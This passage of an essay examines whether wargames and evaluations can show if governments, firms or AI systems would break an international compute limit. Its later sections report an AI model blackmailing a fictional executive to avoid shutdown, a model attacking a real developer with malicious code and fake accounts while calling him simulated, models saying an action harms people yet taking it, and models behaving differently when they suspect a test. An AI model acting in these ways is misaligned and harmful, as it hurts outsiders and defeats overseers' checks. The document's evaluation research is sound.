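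Adl and Williams also had trouble with their records. They planned to run the game in English, Danish and Mandarin. Of the 3,615 games in the archive, they classed only 2,185 as real calls to a model, all of them in English. Another 1,160 appeared to come from a program that had stood in for the models during testing, and the rest were uncertain. They published this check and based their main conclusions on the English games alone. However, the number of choices in that English sample matches all 2,572 English games, so the sample seems to include 387 games, about one in seven, that were uncertain or not real. Missing players are easier to overlook in thousands of automated games than in a room of people, so someone has to check the records.

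Calibrating a model against human players also does not improve the estimate for the game those people played. Suppose that organisers run the compute game 1,000 times with a model, which cheats in 55 per cent of games, and 30 times with former officials, who cheat in 40 per cent. Subtracting the 15-point difference from the model's figure gives the officials' 40 per cent again, with the officials' margin of error of about 18 points, and more runs of the model would not reduce that margin. The model becomes useful when the organisers want to know about a version the officials did not play, such as one with surprise inspections. They must then assume that the model is still 15 points too high, and the studies of wording and language show how easily such a gap can change.

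A safer method is to test whether the model reproduces differences already found between groups of human players. Schneider and colleagues found that teams with a cyber weapon were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert. If a model shows the same pattern, and matches the results of several other experiments, organisers have some reason to trust its answer about inspections. The experiments would have to be absent from the model's training data, because a model could repeat a published finding without reproducing the behaviour behind it. A model calibrated on human players would also share the weaknesses of games with human players, including low stakes and players' knowledge of the genre.

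Organisers can instead combine human and AI players. George Mason University reported on a game in November 2025 in which NATO attachés faced an AI adversary. Panda and Reddie similarly favour using models to write scenarios, suggest an opponent's likely responses and sort the notes afterwards, while people make the decisions. Such games record human decisions, but those decisions are responses to a program. If the program makes threats more readily than a real government would, the officials may also become more aggressive, and an analyst could mistake this for their own inclination.

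Models can stand in for people most safely when organisers are searching for ways around the limit, because a loophole exists no matter who finds it. If a model playing a firm proposes to divide one large training run among several countries, a lawyer and a former inspector can judge whether that would work without asking whether a real executive would think like the model. Thousands of games, played with different models and instructions, would search more widely than a few human teams could in a day. The main constraint would then be the time needed to check the results. If 1,000 games produced 40 distinct schemes and each took a day to assess, one specialist would need eight working weeks.

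## Can role-play show whether AI systems would themselves defect?

The compute limit could fail even if every government and firm wanted to keep it, because an AI system that ran a firm's data centres could start a forbidden training run and hide it. Organisers can study this kind of defection by asking a person to play the AI system, or by putting a real AI system in a simulated data centre and watching what it does. Researchers use the simulation to learn about the model's own conduct, whereas a model playing a head of state stands in for somebody else.

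### A person playing the AI

In June 2025 the AI researcher Steven Adler published an account of playing the AI system in one of the AI Futures Project's exercises. About a dozen people took part, and each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler began by rolling dice to determine his character's values. The dice gave him a system that would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity, though it was not evil. He then had to plan for it, although he was "not actually a superintelligence" and thought a real one would make better plans.

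Nobody knows what a future system would value, so it is reasonable to assign the AI's values by dice. But this also means that the organisers decide how often the AI turns on people. Suppose four faces of a six-sided die give the AI harmful values, and every player who gets such values acts on them. The AI will then defect in about 67 per cent of games, or about 17 per cent if only one face gives it harmful values. Neither figure is evidence about real AI systems.

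The player's strategy is also a guess. Adler could draw on his knowledge of AI research and on stories about rogue machines, but he had no experience of being one. The umpire or the other players must judge whether his plans would work. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another game, in which the players shut down a rogue AI by unplugging servers around the world. They still lost, because a hidden copy remained on a few computers and most of them agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. The ending therefore depended on their opinion of superintelligence, which may have been right.

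A person playing the AI can find loopholes in the safeguards, but the game can't show whether a real AI system would try to use them.

### Putting the system itself in the situation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tries to answer that last question directly. AISI calls this a much harder scientific problem than measuring what a model can do, because researchers must establish whether the model will misbehave given the opportunity. To test whether a system would break the compute limit, researchers might put it in charge of a simulated data centre, give it more work than its quota allows, and leave some unregistered machines it could use.

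Role-play may not show how an AI system would behave outside it, because the system may suspect that the scenario is artificial. Evaluation awareness is a system's belief that its behaviour is being tested, and simulation awareness is its belief that its surroundings are simulated. Either belief may be right or wrong. A system that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than it would in real use, as a learner drives more carefully with an examiner in the car. One that thinks nothing is real may behave worse, as the same person may crash on purpose in a driving game.

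Researchers cannot observe whether a model believes it is in a test or simulation. They look for statements about this in its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do, or ask it afterwards. A model could act on a suspicion it never writes down, so counts of such statements may be too low.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a study of this kind in 2025. It gave models access to a fictional man's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, explained in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had closed off the milder options one by one, for instance by adding that the chief executive was on a plane and out of reach. The study shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but not how often it would face a situation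 with no other way out.

The researchers also compared runs in which Claude Opus 4 stated that the scenario was real with runs in which it stated that the scenario was a test. It resorted to blackmail much more often when it had called the scenario real, as we would expect if suspicion of a test improves behaviour. However, the model's own statements, rather than random assignment, determined which group each run fell into, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

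### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved towards real people whom it had described as simulated. AISI was testing the model with a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and had allowed internet access and turned off the usual safeguards to measure what the model could do. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

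In the most serious run, after the permitted methods failed, the model targeted a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer refused, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise.

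Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Those models had some reason to think that nothing was real, whereas Mythos 5 reached that conclusion from weak evidence in the AISI run.

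The model also behaved differently from Adler's character. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the model was not pursuing goals of its own and stayed on its assigned task throughout. A person playing the AI in the compute game would probably look for a motive, such as survival or power. The incident suggests that a system might break the limit simply because the firm has asked for results it can't deliver within its quota.

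### When a model's answers and actions disagree

If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, clear evidence that the developer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work up to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, and inserted up to 16 corrections indicating in various ways that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue from each version, with a program imitating the internet, or asked it direct questions about what it was doing.

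After about four corrections, the model usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 corrections in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. Even this narrower result is a reason not to rely on interviewing an AI system about the compute limit, because a system could give the right answer about hidden training runs and then start one in the middle of a long and difficult job.

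Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all pointing towards simulation. In 90 per cent of its answers, the model cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. In 17 per cent, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the target must be part of the exercise. That reasoning works only if the exercise had authorised the attack.

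The longer the attack went on, the more often the model said, when asked, that the developer was simulated. Another model reviewed the evidence that Mythos 5 encountered in 25 of these runs. It judged that the evidence pointed against any link between the developer and the exercise in 18 runs and favoured a link in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the conclusions seem to depend on what would let the model finish its task. They suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks in this way, but this explanation is less certain than the behaviour because they had little information about Anthropic's training.

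Anthropic's own replays, as Infobae describes them, suggest that timing matters. When researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn of harm to real people, the share of runs in which the model began the attack fell from 83 to 13 per cent. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of runs, or 5 per cent if the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. These results are compatible with AISI's, because AISI's corrections came after the model had already taken steps against the developer. If a system in a data centre behaved the same way, an inspector's warning would be much more useful before a hidden training run started than halfway through it.

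### Are newer models safer or better at recognising tests?

AISI then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. In each, a model had a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what it wrote in the runs where it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
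|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

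The models' stated reasons affect how much we can infer from the two zeros. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, mostly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might try where the attack was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack was outside its task. By the earlier formula, 300 independent runs without an attempt would put the upper bound on the rate of attempts at about 1 per cent, but only for situations in which the model behaves as it did in the test.

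XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement in the newer Claude models, while AISI cannot rule out that the models recognised a test. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be undergoing a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The newer Claude models did so much more often.

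Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a system breaks a rule 20 per cent of the time when it takes a situation at face value, 2 per cent when it suspects a test of its conduct, and 60 per cent when it thinks nothing is real. If it suspects a test in 5 per cent of runs and thinks nothing is real in 10 per cent, the researchers will see it break the rule in

0.85 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.23,

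or 23 per cent of runs. If its successor suspects a test in 70 per cent of runs and is otherwise identical, the figure falls to about 11 per cent. If it instead thinks nothing is real in 70 per cent of runs, the figure rises to about 47 per cent. The rate at face value is the same in all three cases.

More realistic tests would reduce both distortions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated coding work look like AISI's everyday use of Claude. They gave models pairs of records and asked which was more likely to come from a test. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research still looked more like tests than real use did. The researchers found no sabotage in the four models they tested, but warn that a model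 might sabotage research only when highly confident of not being caught.

The remaining suspicion may come from the task itself. Few AI systems have yet worked in situations where they could do serious damage, so a chance to do so looks like a test however realistic the simulation is. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the same tasks also occur in real use, because they would arouse the same suspicion there.

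The drafters of the compute limit could therefore have inspectors regularly plant fake opportunities to cheat in working data centres, so that a system could never be sure whether an opportunity was real. A system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would then behave well all the time. But a system that behaves badly when it thinks nothing is real might become more dangerous, because the fakes would give it more reason to think that.

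Researchers can avoid the problem for small breaches by making the breaches real. They could give a system a small cluster of real machines with a quota, and leave a few spare machines connected that it has no permission to use. If the system used them, it would have broken its rule, whatever it believed about its surroundings, and the harm would be a little wasted electricity. Researchers would still have to assume that a system that takes a few machines would also take a thousand.

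### Does misbehaviour count when a system thinks nothing is real?

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model states that it is in a simulation. The obvious objection is that we do not judge people this way. Some players of SIGNAL used nuclear weapons at random, and nobody concluded that they were dangerous, because a game with no stakes permits things that real life does not.

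But people seldom mistake real life for a game, as a model did in July. How much we should discount simulated misbehaviour therefore depends on how often a system makes that mistake in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for simulation awareness in its internal use of its models. At that rate, if a system misbehaved in 30 per cent of the tasks in which it wrongly thought nothing was real, it would misbehave for this reason in about 2 of every 1,000 tasks. Most tasks offer no chance to break a compute limit, but a system running a large data centre for thirty years would carry out a great many tasks.

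Suppose that a system that would break the limit in real use cheats in 60 per cent of the runs in which it calls everything simulated, and that a safe system cheats in 30 per cent of such runs because it treats simulations as games. One case of cheating then gives a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of the system being dangerous. If safe systems took simulations seriously and cheated in only 2 per cent of such runs, the ratio would be 30 to 1. The advice is right that the cheating is evidence, but it may be much weaker evidence than the same behaviour from a system that took its surroundings to be real.

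Good behaviour from a system that suspects a test should be discounted much more heavily. If a dangerous system behaved well in 95 per cent of such runs and a safe one in 99 per cent, good behaviour would be only 1.04 times as likely from the safe system as from the dangerous one. As with reluctant or eager human players, results that go against the distortion are the most informative, so cheating is more worrying when a system suspects a test, and keeping the rules is more reassuring when it thinks nothing is real.

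Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the main analysis of their replays because it showed so much simulation awareness that they couldn't trust the conclusions. In the 100 challenges, it said in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent. At least 21 per cent of its runs must therefore have contained both the statement and the attempt, and at least 57 per cent must have contained the statement without the attempt. So believing that nothing was real did not by itself lead Astra to attack. It may have held back in some of those runs because it also suspected that its conduct was being tested.

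### From today's systems to the 2040s

A compute agreement signed now would have to survive AI systems that nobody has built yet. A company that replaced its main model every six months would release 60 models over thirty years. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and it had two successors by November, when the blogger thezvi reviewed the second in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Developers use older models as evidence about newer ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with the company's earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

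AISI's challenges suggest that the rate of attempted attacks can change sharply from one model to the next. It rose from 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 60 per cent for Mythos 5, then fell to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 4.8 ran out of room to work in most of its runs, so its rate could have been higher in longer ones. Even so, a test of any one of these models would have been a poor guide to the next. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, though part of that rise could come from simulation awareness.

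If ten successive models kept to the limit in every test, that would be no stronger evidence than ten games in which nothing went wrong. The eleventh model might differ from the first ten if companies change how they train their models.

The tests may also become less informative if later systems keep getting better at spotting simulations and the simulations do not improve as quickly. GPT-5.5 stated in fewer than 10 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra in 89 per cent.

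Findings about why models misbehave may hold for longer than measured rates of misbehaviour. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right that rewarding task completion encourages models to find excuses, later systems trained in the same way could have the same fault, even if they are better at recognising tests. Researchers with access to the training process could check this by training two models that differ only in their rewards. The drafters of the agreement could then ask about training methods as well as test scores.

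The agreement could also require new tests for every new system that manages a data centre. Those tests might miss a defection, so the inspectors would need records that the system cannot write or alter, such as readings from their own electricity meters.
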